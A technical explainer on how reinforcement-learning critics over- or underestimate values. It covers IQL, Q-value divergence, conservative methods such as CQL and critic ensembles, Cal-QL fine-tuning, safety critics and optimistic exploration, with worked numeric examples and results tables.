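$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2\,\big], \qquad u = \bar{Q}(s,a) - V(s)$$

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a))^2\big]$$

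The indicator 𝟙(u < 0) is 1 when the logged action is worth less than V(s) and 0 otherwise. The error therefore has weight τ when the action is worth more than V(s) and 1 − τ when it is worth less. The solution for V(s) is called an expectile. It equals the average value of the logged actions when τ = 0.5 and approaches their highest value as τ approaches 1.

How close it gets depends on how common the good actions are. Suppose a state has two logged actions, one worth 0 and the other worth 1. The expectile is then:

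| Share of the data with the better action | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.7 | τ = 0.9 | τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

Kostrikov and colleagues prove that, if both losses are minimized exactly, V never exceeds the value of the best policy restricted to logged actions and converges to that value as τ approaches 1. In practice, a very high τ makes training harder. They used τ = 0.9 for mazes and 0.7 for most other tasks.

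For τ below 1, V is also the true value of a policy that favors the better logged actions. At the minimum of the loss, the weighted errors cancel, so V(s) is an average of action values in which actions better than V(s) count τ/(1 − τ) times as much as worse ones. The policy favors the better actions by the same factor.

The IQL agent, however, follows a different policy, which imitates the logged actions with weights of exp(β(Q − V)) and has no effect on the critic. In the example with equally common actions and τ = 0.7, V is 0.7. With β = 3, which Kostrikov and colleagues used for locomotion, the agent picks the better action 95% of the time and earns 0.95 on average. With β = 0.5, their setting for robot manipulation, it picks that action 62% of the time and earns 0.62. V is therefore too low for the first agent and too high for the second, even though no extrapolation is involved.

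Kostrikov and colleagues train V separately because an expectile of the whole target would overvalue actions that occasionally have lucky outcomes. For example, an action that earns 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise has an average of 1, but the expectile of its outcomes at τ = 0.9 is 5. IQL therefore averages over outcomes in Q and applies the expectile only across actions.

They compared IQL with other methods on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. On six mazes, where a four-legged robot had to find a goal and the data contained few or no good complete routes, IQL totaled 378 out of 600. CQL, which penalizes high estimates for unseen actions, totaled 304, and a method that improved on the data policy only once totaled 125. On nine locomotion tasks, where the data included many good episodes, IQL totaled 692, CQL 699 and the one-step method 685. IQL's advantage was mostly in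 tasks that required stitching together parts of different episodes.

*From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) still uses IQL as a component and describes its estimates as conservative. They are conservative compared with a maximum over all actions, but with τ above 0.5 they are higher than the average value of the logged actions.

Even a cautiously trained critic can give inaccurate values if the agent later uses it to evaluate unseen actions. Feng, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World*, trained a critic with IQL's method and used it in a planner that compares action sequences. Because the planner could consider unseen actions, they penalized sequences on which an ensemble of critics disagreed. With both changes, a real robot arm succeeded in 72% of reaching attempts before any further training, compared with 50% for the original planner.

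Avoiding all extrapolation can also limit an agent's performance. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites DMG, a method that adds actions slightly outside the data to the target, as evidence that limited extrapolation can help. In *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) compute the target with an action close to the policy's own but shifted toward actions that two critics agree have a high estimated value.

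### How values on fixed data excite themselves

Extrapolation error can also lead to divergence through the feedback behind the deadly triad. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, call the process self-excitation. They measure how strongly an update at one input *x* changes the network's output at another input *x′* by

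$$k(x', x) = \nabla_\theta Q(x') \cdot \nabla_\theta Q(x)$$

Let *x* be a logged state and action, and let *x\** be the next state paired with the action the policy prefers there. An update moves the target more than the estimate if γk(x\*, x) > k(x, x). In the two-state critic, the gradients are 1 and 2, so this condition is again 2γ > 1.

For a whole dataset, Yue and colleagues put these quantities into a matrix, γG(X\*, X) − G(X, X), where each G contains the values of *k* for all pairs of inputs. They prove that the errors diverge if the matrix has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. The proof assumes that the policy's preferred actions and the pattern of *k* have stabilized. Both did stabilize in their experiments, though they could not fully explain why.

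In one test with a two-layer network and plain gradient descent, the theory predicted that the inverse of the value estimate would fall linearly. Yue and colleagues fitted a line to steps 450 to 500. Extended forward, the line reached zero at step 605, the same step at which training broke down.

Standard networks are prone to extrapolation error because an update can have its largest effect far from the data. In a two-dimensional example, an update at (0.1, 0.2) changed the network's output about 4.5 times as much at (4, 4) as at the original point. With layer normalization, the effect was greatest at the original point and faded with distance.

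Yue and colleagues then trained established offline methods on 1% of the transitions from the nine D4RL locomotion datasets. They picked the transitions at random, so the transition that followed a sampled one was often missing. Values diverged in every method, including those that constrain the policy or penalize unseen actions. Adding layer normalization raised CQL's total score from 50 to 300. It raised the score of TD3+BC, a version of TD3 that also imitates the data, from 70 to 228. Both methods score nearly 700 with the full data, so normalization recovered only part of the loss. Normalization made little difference when the methods were trained on the full data.

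A stronger constraint isn't always a substitute for layer normalization. In a large maze, a method that weakly constrained the agent to the data did fairly well at first, but then its values diverged and its score fell to zero. With a constraint 20 times as strong, the agent copied the poor routes in the data and never got out. The weak constraint worked with layer normalization. The theory leaves out slowly updated target networks, which most practical methods use.

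### Preferred actions at the edge of the action space

Yue and colleagues also found that the policy's preferred actions moved to the limits of the allowed range when values diverged. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) shows that this can happen even when no unseen action enters the training target. The study trained critics on the next logged actions, as in SARSA, and then trained a policy only to maximize the critic's output. The table gives the average action size as a fraction of the maximum.

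| Dataset | Logged actions | Maximizing actions | Maximizing actions, layer normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Robot hand with a pen | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Small ant maze | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Very large ant maze | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A likely reason is that common networks become nearly linear outside the data. If the estimates are rising in some direction at the edge of the data, they keep rising beyond it, so the highest estimate is at the limit of the action space. With many action dimensions, an upward slope in just one is enough to move the policy away from the actions in the dataset.

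Layer normalization hardly changed the result, although it prevented divergence in Yue and colleagues' tests. A critic can therefore assign stable, plausible values to logged actions and still favor extreme, untried ones. To reverse the slope, the 2025 study penalizes actions far outside the allowed range and combines layer normalization with larger rewards.

### Extrapolation error while the agent is still acting

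Agents that collect their own data can have the same problem for a time. *For SALE* (Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues, 2023) gave the critic a learned description of each state and action as extra input. On the simulated robot Ant, where an action is 8 numbers, this added 256 inputs that also depended on the action. Performance generally improved, but individual runs had sudden drops in reward that coincided with jumps in the value estimates, even though the target used the lower of two critics' estimates.

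Changing the size of either the action-dependent inputs or the replay buffer made the estimates more or less stable. The estimates could be stabilized without removing the extra description of the state. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that unseen actions give the network more unusual inputs when so many of those inputs depend on the action.

Their solution was to record the lowest and highest estimates for state-action pairs in the replay buffer and limit the next-state value in each target to that range. If the estimates for logged pairs lie between 0 and 400, an estimate of 5,000 for an unseen action is reduced to 400. The limited estimate may still be wrong, but an online agent needs the limit only until it tries the action and observes the result.

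## Conservative critics that output lower bounds

An offline agent can't test its estimates, so many offline methods train a conservative critic, which tends to output values below the true ones, especially where data are scarce. The general rule, called pessimism, is to choose actions using estimates that probably do not exceed the true value.

### Why pessimism helps on fixed data

Suppose a dataset contains 100 tries of one action, whose true average reward is 0.5, and one try of each of ten other actions, whose true average reward is 0. Each reward has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten single rewards is about 1.54 on average, so an agent that picks the action with the highest observed average picks one of these ten about 97% of the time. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this spurious correlation, because the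 agent's choice and the error in the chosen estimate both depend on the same data.

If the agent subtracts three standard errors from each observed average, the good action loses 0.3 and each of the others loses 3, so the agent picks the good action more than 99% of the time. But the same penalty would usually make the agent reject one of the rare actions even if its true value were 2.

Jin and colleagues extend this idea to whole episodes. Their algorithm works backward from the last step. At each step it estimates the training target from the data, subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a), and picks the action with the highest result. With high probability, such as 95%, the penalty must be at least as large as the error in the estimated target for every state and action at once. When this holds, the Bellman error of the penalized critic is between −2Γ and 0.

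To see what this guarantees, let V̂ be the critic's value for the starting state and π̂ the policy it produces. The agent's loss compared with an optimal policy splits into two parts:

$$V^* - V^{\hat\pi} = (\hat{V} - V^{\hat\pi}) + (V^* - \hat{V})$$

The difference V̂ − V^π̂ is the critic's value error for its own policy. It equals the sum of the Bellman errors along that policy's path, so it can't be positive. The difference V* − V̂ is at most the sum of 2Γ along the optimal policy's path, because the agent always picks the best penalized action. Together these give

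$$V^* - V^{\hat\pi} \le 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_h \Gamma(s_h,a_h)\Big]$$

The limit depends only on how well the data cover the states and actions of the optimal policy. In the example with a single decision, 10,000 tries of the best action would reduce its penalty to 0.03. The agent would then lose at most 0.06, however rarely the dataset contained the other actions. Jin and colleagues also prove that, when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no method can guarantee a much smaller loss.

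The penalty can easily be larger than necessary. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) explains that a penalty based only on the number of tries, *n*, has to allow for the largest possible variation in the return. For an episode of 100 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, this penalty is on the order of 100/√n, or 20 after 25 tries. A penalty that uses the estimated variance is much smaller if outcomes are fairly predictable. If the return has a standard deviation of 5, the main part of this penalty is on the order of 5/√25 = 1.

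Pessimism also can't make up for a critic that can't represent its targets. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study linear critics whose best possible fit to a target can still be wrong by ε. When an agent can gather its own data, the resulting loss grows in proportion to ε. They prove that on fixed data it can grow in proportion to √ε, even if the data cover the policy the agent has to match. If ε is 0.01, √ε is 0.1, ten times as large.

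### How conservative Q-learning lowers values

Counting tries doesn't work for a neural network with continuous states and actions. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead add a penalty to the critic's training loss. In their method, CQL, the loss is

$$L = \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

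The last part is the usual squared error against the target *y*. The part in large parentheses pushes down the values of actions from a chosen policy μ and pushes up the values of actions in the data, and α sets the strength of both effects.

If a table stores the values, we can solve for the result exactly. Let β(a) be the share of the data in state *s* that uses action *a*. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to Q(s, a) to zero gives

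$$\alpha\,(\mu(a) - \beta(a)) + \beta(a)\,(Q(s,a) - y) = 0$$

$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a)}{\beta(a)} - 1\right)$$

CQL therefore lowers an action's value if μ picks the action more often than the data do, and raises it if μ picks it less often. Suppose a state has two actions, one in 90% of the data and the other in 10%, while μ picks each half of the time. With α = 1, the changes are:

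| Action | Share of data, β | Probability under μ | Change from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.44 |
| Rare | 0.1 | 0.5 | −4.00 |

The average change under μ is 0.5 × 0.44 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.78. Under the data's own action frequencies, the changes cancel exactly. The critic's output is therefore too low on average under μ, although it is too high for the common action.

The average under μ can never rise, because some algebra turns the average reduction into α times a sum of squares:

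$$\sum_a \mu(a)\left(\frac{\mu(a)}{\beta(a)} - 1\right) = \sum_a \frac{(\mu(a)-\beta(a))^2}{\beta(a)}$$

This sum is the Pearson χ² divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It is zero only if μ matches the data. Bootstrapping adds up the reductions from later steps, so a reduction of 1.78 in every state of an endless task would make the values 178 too low at γ = 0.99.

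The reduction grows quickly when a policy prefers rare actions. If the policy always picks the same action, the formula gives a reduction of 1 when that action makes up half of the data, 9 when it makes up 10%, and 99 when it makes up 1%. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained CQL on mixtures of expert and random data for two simulated robots and found that its performance fell as the share of random data rose. One likely reason is that good actions became rarer and CQL penalized them more heavily, although there was also less expert data to learn from.

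CQL can also change the ranking of actions. In the two-action example, if both targets are 10, CQL outputs 10.44 for the common action and 6 for the rare one. This gap is useful if the rare action's target is unreliable. But if the rare action's target is 13 and correct, CQL outputs 9 for it, which is still below 10.44, so the agent picks the worse action.

### A bound on every action or on the average

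Kumar and colleagues prove separate theorems for two versions of the loss. The simpler version leaves out the term that pushes up the values of logged actions. Its solution in a table is y − αμ/β, which lowers the common action's value by 0.56 and the rare one's by 5. With high probability, this version's output is at or below the true value for every action in every state in the dataset, provided that μ gives probability only to actions that appear in the data and α is large enough to outweigh sampling error.

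The theorem for the full loss gives a weaker guarantee. If μ equals π, the policy under evaluation, then the average output over π's actions is at or below V^π(s). Outputs for individual actions can still be too high, as the common action's is in the example. In exchange, the average is closer to V^π(s) than with the simpler loss. In the example, the full loss lowers the average by 1.78 and the simpler loss lowers it by 2.78.

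This theorem also needs a large enough α, and the required α rises as π becomes more similar to the data. In any state where they match exactly, the penalty is zero for any α, so a lucky sample can still make the estimate too high. More data reduce the sampling error, so a smaller α is enough.

During training, the policy changes along with the critic. In the most common version of CQL, μ is proportional to exp(Q), so actions with higher current estimates get more probability. Kumar and colleagues prove that the critic still underestimates the policy's value on average if the policy stays close enough to μ, so they train the actor more slowly than the critic.

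The paper's main theorems assume that the critic is a table with a separate value for each state and action. The paper extends the lower bound on the average value to linear critics and a simplified type of neural network, but leaves deep networks in general to future work. The difference between tables and deep networks matters in practice, since CQL's values diverged when Yue and colleagues trained it on 1% of the usual data.

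### How far the estimates were from actual returns

Kumar and colleagues also measured the critic's error by averaging its predicted value over states in the dataset and subtracting the learned policy's actual discounted return. They compared CQL with taking the minimum of 2 to 20 critics and with BEAR, which keeps the policy close to the data but doesn't penalize the critic. The table gives this error for three datasets from the simulated robot Hopper.

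| Dataset | CQL | CQL, simpler loss | Minimum of 2 critics | Minimum of 20 critics | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-trained and expert policies | −43.2 | −151.4 | 3.7 million | 24,050 | 65.9 |
| Mixed policies | −10.9 | −22.9 | 15 million | 2,470 | 1,399 |
| Half-trained policy | −7.5 | −156.7 | 26 trillion | 885,000 | 4.3 |

Both versions of CQL underestimated returns on average on all three datasets, and the full loss was closer to the true values, as the theorems predict. For scale, an agent that earns 3.3 per step, about what TD3 reaches on Hopper, has a discounted return of about 330 at γ = 0.99. CQL's largest error is about an eighth of that. On the data from a half-trained policy, BEAR overestimated returns, but its error was smaller than CQL's. A negative average error doesn't show that the critic's estimate was too low in every state, and all three datasets come from the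 same robot.

The millions and trillions probably come from self-excitation among the values of unseen actions.

CQL's advantage was greatest when the data mixed good and bad behavior. On a Walker2d dataset of random and expert episodes, it scored 91.1 on a scale where 100 is expert performance, while none of the five other methods scored above 2.7. On expert data for HalfCheetah, plain imitation scored slightly higher than CQL, 107.0 to 104.8.

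### Lower bounds from many critics

The minimum of 20 critics overestimated badly in these tests, but a much larger ensemble can work. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) introduced SAC-N, which extends SAC from two critics to N and uses the lowest estimate both in the target and to train the actor. With a large enough N, SAC-N clearly outperformed CQL on two of the standard datasets.

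If the critics' estimates for an action are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the minimum is below their mean by the following amounts on average:

| Number of critics | Average reduction |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 50 | 2.25σ |
| 500 | 3.04σ |

The minimum therefore acts like a penalty on disagreement between critics. Training pulls all the critics toward the same targets for logged actions, so σ is small for those actions and larger for unfamiliar ones. If σ is 1 for a logged action and 10 for an unfamiliar one, taking the minimum of 500 critics lowers the first action's value by about 3 and the second's by about 30. An and colleagues confirmed this with ten critics on HalfCheetah, where the minimum lowered the values of random actions much more than those of logged actions.

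The reduction grows slowly with N, so SAC-N can require a lot of compute. On the Hopper data from a half-trained policy, it needed 500 critics to learn stably. Kumar and colleagues found that 20 critics overestimated by 885,000 on the same dataset.

The critics' slopes help explain why so many critics are needed. Suppose two critics give the same value to a logged action, and both values rise by 3 for each unit of change in the action. Two units away, both values are 6 higher, so taking the minimum applies no penalty. If one critic's value instead falls by 1 per unit, the changes are +6 and −2, and the minimum is 2 below the logged action's value. Critics with similar slopes can therefore give similarly high values far from the data, even though nothing in the data supports them.

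EDAC, a second method from the same paper, trains the critics to have different slopes near logged actions. The slope with respect to the action is a vector, ∇Q. After scaling each critic's vector to length 1, the total variance of the vectors is

$$1 - \Big\|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\Big\|^2$$

EDAC increases this variance by penalizing the length of the average vector. It needs as few as a tenth of SAC-N's critics. Unlike CQL, it doesn't have to sample unfamiliar actions to push their values down.

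### When shared pessimistic targets raise a value

*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes SAC-N's minimum as a conservative estimate of the expected return. In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) show that the minimum isn't guaranteed to be conservative when all the critics train toward one shared pessimistic target. Lowering some targets can raise the estimates for other actions.

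For example, suppose every critic is a straight-line function of the action and the data contain actions 0 and 1. A critic's value for the untried action 2 is then

$$Q(2) = 2\,Q(1) - Q(0)$$

If a shared pessimistic target lowers Q(0) by 4 and leaves Q(1) unchanged, every critic's Q(2) rises by 4. The spread among the critics' estimates of Q(2) does not grow, so a final deduction based on that spread might be only 1. The pessimistic estimate of Q(2) would then be 3 higher than it would be without pessimism.

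Ghasemipour and colleagues prove a general version for very wide neural networks, where the pessimistic value is the critics' mean minus their standard deviation. They also simulated random datasets with linear critics 1,000 times and discarded runs in which the values could diverge. In 221 of the runs, the shared targets raised the estimate for at least one state and action.

MSG avoids this by training each critic toward its own estimates. It adds pessimism only when the actor chooses actions, using the mean of the critics' estimates minus a multiple of their standard deviation. The result can still be above the true value if the mean is too high by more than the amount subtracted.

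The choice of target mattered most in the D4RL mazes that require stitching. The versions with shared targets failed completely in the medium and large mazes, with either 4 or 64 critics. In one large maze, MSG scored 72.6 with 64 critics and 46.8 with 4, compared with reported scores of 39.6 for IQL and 15.8 for CQL. The researchers tuned MSG's settings separately for each maze, which favors MSG in the comparison.

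The evidence is less clear for movement tasks such as Hopper. With 4 critics, the shared minimum did as well as MSG. With 64, its performance dropped significantly on 7 of 12 datasets, whereas An and colleagues found that adding critics helped on the two datasets where they varied the number. MSG also needed CQL's penalty on some narrow datasets. If the data contain only expert actions, the critics have no examples of bad actions, and their disagreement is a poor guide to the size of their errors.

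With 64 separate critics, MSG trained about a ninth as fast as with one. Versions whose critics shared most of their parameters were faster but unreliable in the mazes.

The method of Zhang and colleagues needs only two critics. When computing the target, it shifts the action in the direction that most raises the lower of the two critics' estimates. The permitted shift shrinks to zero during training, so the targets eventually use the policy's own actions.

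### When low values spoil later training

Researchers often train an agent on fixed data and then let it keep learning by acting. In this setting, very low values can do harm even if they rank the logged actions correctly. Suppose the offline policy is worth 100 but the critic values it at 20. The agent then tries a new action worth 50. As the critic learns the action's true value, the action looks better than the policy, and the agent switches to it.

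*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai et al., 2023) reports this pattern in a task where a robot picks up an object and places it in a bowl. At the end of offline training, CQL's values were far below the actual returns. The success rate dropped when online training began, then recovered while the values rose to the correct range.

Their method, Cal-QL, stops CQL from pushing values below those of a reference policy. It replaces the part of the loss that pushes values down with

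$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V^{\text{ref}}(s)\big)\big]$$

Once Q(s, a) falls below V^ref(s), lowering it further no longer reduces the loss. The reference is usually the policy that collected the data, because its value can be estimated from the returns in the dataset without bootstrapping. Nakamoto and colleagues call a critic calibrated if its average value for the learned policy is at least the reference value in every state in the data. This condition differs from Bellman calibration.

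If the reference policy in the example is worth 60, the critic should value the learned policy at 60 or more, so the new action worth 50 no longer looks better, though one worth 70 still could. The correction therefore protects the agent best when the data come from a good policy.

The researchers tested the method on 11 tasks, including mazes and robot manipulation. The table gives average scores out of 100.

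| Method | Before online training | After online training |
|---|---|---|
| CQL throughout | 42 | 71 |
| CQL, then SAC without the penalty | 42 | 29 |
| IQL | 50 | 69 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 |

Dropping the penalty at the start of online training lowered the average score. CQL and Cal-QL differed most in turning a pen with a robot hand, where CQL fell from 55 to 13 and Cal-QL rose from 79 to 99. In a maze with diverse data, the two methods performed about the same, because CQL's values were already above the reference almost everywhere. With narrow data from a fixed route, CQL's values were much too low and its performance didn't recover.

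Correcting the scale doesn't always prevent a drop. In *SMAC*, de Lara and Shkurti (2026) started from agents trained with Cal-QL, or with CQL where returns were unavailable, and continued training them with ordinary SAC. Performance often fell at first. They then mixed the network parameters from before and after online training in different proportions. In tasks with a drop, the mixtures performed worse than either original network, which suggests that training had to pass through a region of poor policies. More data didn't solve the problem, even when the dataset was large enough to learn an optimal policy.

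SMAC adds a penalty that trains the critic's slope with respect to the action to match the direction in which actions become more likely in the data, with an emphasis on successful episodes. Values then rise from unfamiliar actions toward familiar ones, so SMAC doesn't need to push down the values of all unfamiliar actions. On six tasks, performance didn't drop when online training began, and on four of them the total shortfall from optimal performance was 34–58% smaller than with the best alternative. SMAC also uses a different optimizer, so the penalty may not account for the whole improvement.

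### Safety critics that overestimate failure

A critic can also predict the chance of failure, such as a robot falling over, from a signal that is 1 when the agent fails and 0 otherwise. Overestimating this chance is the cautious error. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2021), Bharadhwaj and colleagues reverse the sign of CQL's penalty to encourage such overestimates. During exploration, their agent rejects actions whose estimated chance of failure exceeds a threshold.

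In a table, the output becomes

$$Q_{\text{fail}}(s,a) = y + \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a)}{\beta(a)} - 1\right)$$

In the earlier example, the two actions have data shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and equal probability under μ. If both targets are 0.1 and α is 0.05, the rare action's estimated chance of failure rises to 0.3, so a threshold of 0.2 rules it out. The average under μ rises to 0.19, which is cautious. But the common action's estimate falls to 0.078, so a threshold of 0.09 would allow an action that fails 10% of the time. An agent that checks actions one by one needs a bound on every action. The simpler loss with its sign reversed would provide one, but it would also reject more safe actions.

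## Optimistic value estimates for exploration

An agent that gathers its own data can correct a high estimate by trying the action, but a low estimate may keep it from trying the action at all. Suppose an agent has learned that one action is worth 5 and has never tried a second action, which is worth 8. If the critic values the second action at 2, a greedy agent never tries it. If the critic values it at 10, the agent tries it and learns its true value. If the second action were worth only 1, the high estimate would lead the agent to try a poor action a few times.

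An agent that follows optimism under uncertainty values an unfamiliar action near the best it could plausibly be, then lowers the value as data arrive. A conservative critic instead gives unfamiliar actions low values, because an offline agent can't try an action and learn from its failure.

### Optimistic starting values

The simplest way to apply the rule is to start every estimate high. On the three-state chain, no return can exceed 1, so suppose every entry starts at 1. The agent always takes the action with the highest estimate and goes up if there is a tie. With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 1, the table changes as follows:

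| State and action | Start | After episode 1 | After episode 2 | After episode 3 | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, up | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S1, down | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| S2, up | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| S2, down | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| S3, up | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| S3, down | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first episode the agent goes up from S1 and earns nothing. In the second it tries each of the other five actions and reaches the reward after seven moves. In the third it walks straight down. It never makes a random move. If every entry had started at 0, the same agent would have gone up from S1 in every episode and never found the reward. One entry is still too high at the end, but the agent doesn't need to correct it because going down from S2 already has a higher estimate.

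Machado, Srinivasan and Bowling (2014), in *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this method usually requires knowing the scale of the rewards. If the entries on the chain start at 10 instead of 1, the third episode takes 65 moves instead of three, because the agent goes back and forth until the inflated values have decayed. *ReversedQ* (2026) reports a similar problem in an algorithm whose starting values were twice the highest possible return, where halving them had a large effect on learning.

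Starting values are less dependable in a neural network. A researcher can make all its outputs high at first, but training on familiar actions also changes the outputs for untried ones. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) therefore adds the optimism separately, using the number of times N(s, a) that the agent has tried the action:

$$Q^+(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \frac{C}{(N(s,a)+1)^M}$$

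With C = 1 and M = 2, for example, the bonus is 1 for an untried action, 0.25 after one try and 0.01 after nine. The agent uses Q⁺ both to choose actions and to compute training targets.

The R-max algorithm (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) uses optimistic estimates of rewards instead of values. The agent keeps a model of its environment in which every action in every state initially gives the highest possible reward. It follows the best policy according to this model and updates the model from what it observes. The policy either leads to unfamiliar states, which the agent then learns about, or stays among familiar ones, where the model predicts its reward accurately. In the second case, no other policy can be much better, because the model overestimates the alternatives. R-max reaches nearly optimal average reward in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

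### Q-learning with upper confidence bounds

An upper confidence bound is a number that the true value probably doesn't exceed. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, add such a bound to table-based Q-learning. Their episodes last H steps, each reward is between 0 and 1, and there is no discounting, so no return can exceed H. Every entry starts at H, and the agent always takes the action with the highest entry. When it takes an action for the *t*-th time at a given step of the episode, the update is

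$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha_t\,[\,r + V(s') + b_t\,]$$

$$\alpha_t = \frac{H+1}{H+t}, \qquad b_t = c\sqrt{\frac{H^3\iota}{t}}$$

Here V(s′) is the highest entry at the next state, capped at H. The constant *c* scales the bonus *b*, and ι is a logarithmic factor that depends on the size of the problem and the required confidence. The first step size is 1, so the first update erases the starting value, and after that the optimism comes from the bonus.

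A one-step task with two actions shows how the bonus shrinks. Action A always gives a reward of 0.5, and action B always gives 0.3. The bonus is 0.4/√t, chosen to keep the numbers small.

| Trial | Tries of A so far | Estimate of A | Tries of B so far | Estimate of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | A (tie) |
| 2 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 1.000 | B |
| 3 | 1 | 0.900 | 1 | 0.700 | A |
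| 9 | 7 | 0.693 | 1 | 0.700 | B |
| 22 | 19 | 0.620 | 2 | 0.622 | B |

The agent next tries B on trial 53. By then it has tried A 49 times, and its estimate of A is too high by only 0.076. Both estimates stay above the true values, but the excess is smaller for the action the agent has tried more, so it returns to B less and less often.

Jin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every entry stays at or above Q* throughout training. They work backward from the last step of the episode. An entry's error is an average of the errors at the next states, plus sampling noise, plus the accumulated bonus. If the later errors aren't negative and the bonus is at least as large as the noise, the entry can't be below Q*.

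This limits how much reward the agent gives up while learning. Let V̂ be the critic's value for the starting state and π the agent's current policy. Since V̂ is at least V*,

$$V^* - V^\pi \le \hat{V} - V^\pi$$

The right side is the critic's value error for the policy the agent is following. A large loss therefore requires a large overestimate, and the agent reduces the overestimate by visiting the states responsible for it. With S states and A actions, the total loss over T steps is at most about √(H⁴SAT), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the bound on the average loss per episode halves each time the number of episodes quadruples. A more precise bonus that uses the observed variance reduces the main term to √(H³SAT), and no algorithm can do better than √(H²SAT).

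Random exploration can be far slower. In the combination lock task, the agent has to pick one particular action at each of the first H/2 steps, and any mistake rules out a reward for the rest of the episode. If Q-learning starts at zero and explores by ε-greedy selection, its table stays at zero until the agent happens to get the whole sequence right. With H = 20 and four actions, this takes about a million episodes on average.

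However, the guarantee requires a very large bonus. With H = 10, *c* = 1 and ι = 10, the bonus is 100/√t. The highest possible return is 10, but the bonus doesn't fall to 10 until the hundredth try, or to 1 until the ten-thousandth.

*Actor-Critics Can Achieve Optimal Sample Efficiency* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to an actor-critic method. With high probability, the critic's Bellman error is nonnegative for every policy. Since value error is the sum of Bellman errors along a policy's path, such a critic can't underestimate any policy's value.

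### How optimism differs from overestimation

Maximization bias also raises estimates above the true values, but it doesn't depend on how little the agent knows about an action. Van Hasselt points out that the starting estimate of $0 in his roulette experiment was already optimistic, yet Q-learning's estimates were far above it after 100,000 trials. By then, a bonus proportional to 1/√t would have shrunk to about 0.3% of its original size.

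Van Hasselt treats optimism and maximization bias as separate. An agent can use double Q-learning to avoid the bias and still start both value tables high, so that it tries unfamiliar actions. In a later paper, van Hasselt and colleagues add that the bias appears only after updates, and call it "overoptimism in the face of apparent certainty". The bias can be harmful when the inflated values are not concentrated on states that the agent needs to learn more about.

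The step size affects how quickly either kind of inflation fades. Jin and colleagues avoid a step size of 1/*t*, which would give the earliest and most inflated targets as much weight as the latest. Their step size gives most of the weight to roughly the last 1/H of the updates.

The number of tries alone doesn't show whether an action's value is inflated by optimism or by maximization bias. An agent may have opened a door a thousand times and still value opening it highly because it has never explored the room behind it. Bootstrapping carries the optimism about the room back to the door. This optimism is useful, and it fades once the agent has explored the room.

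High estimates also help only if the agent learns from the actions they lead to. *Adjoint Guidance Flow* (2026) used a fixed critic to choose among actions proposed by MolmoAct2, a model that controls robots. As the number of candidates grew, the predicted advantage of the chosen action rose steadily, but the actual success rate collapsed on all four sets of tasks. Choosing from more candidates favored unusual actions with inflated estimates, and the fixed critic could not learn from their failures. The same critic helped when it made only small corrections to the model's own actions.

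### Optimistic Actor-Critic

Optimism is harder to use with deep networks because their estimates already contain large errors. *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Pacchiano, Ball et al., 2020) explains that an optimistic estimate has to exceed the true value without being so inaccurate that it misleads the agent. In the paper's experiments, inaccuracy was a much greater problem with deep networks than with tables.

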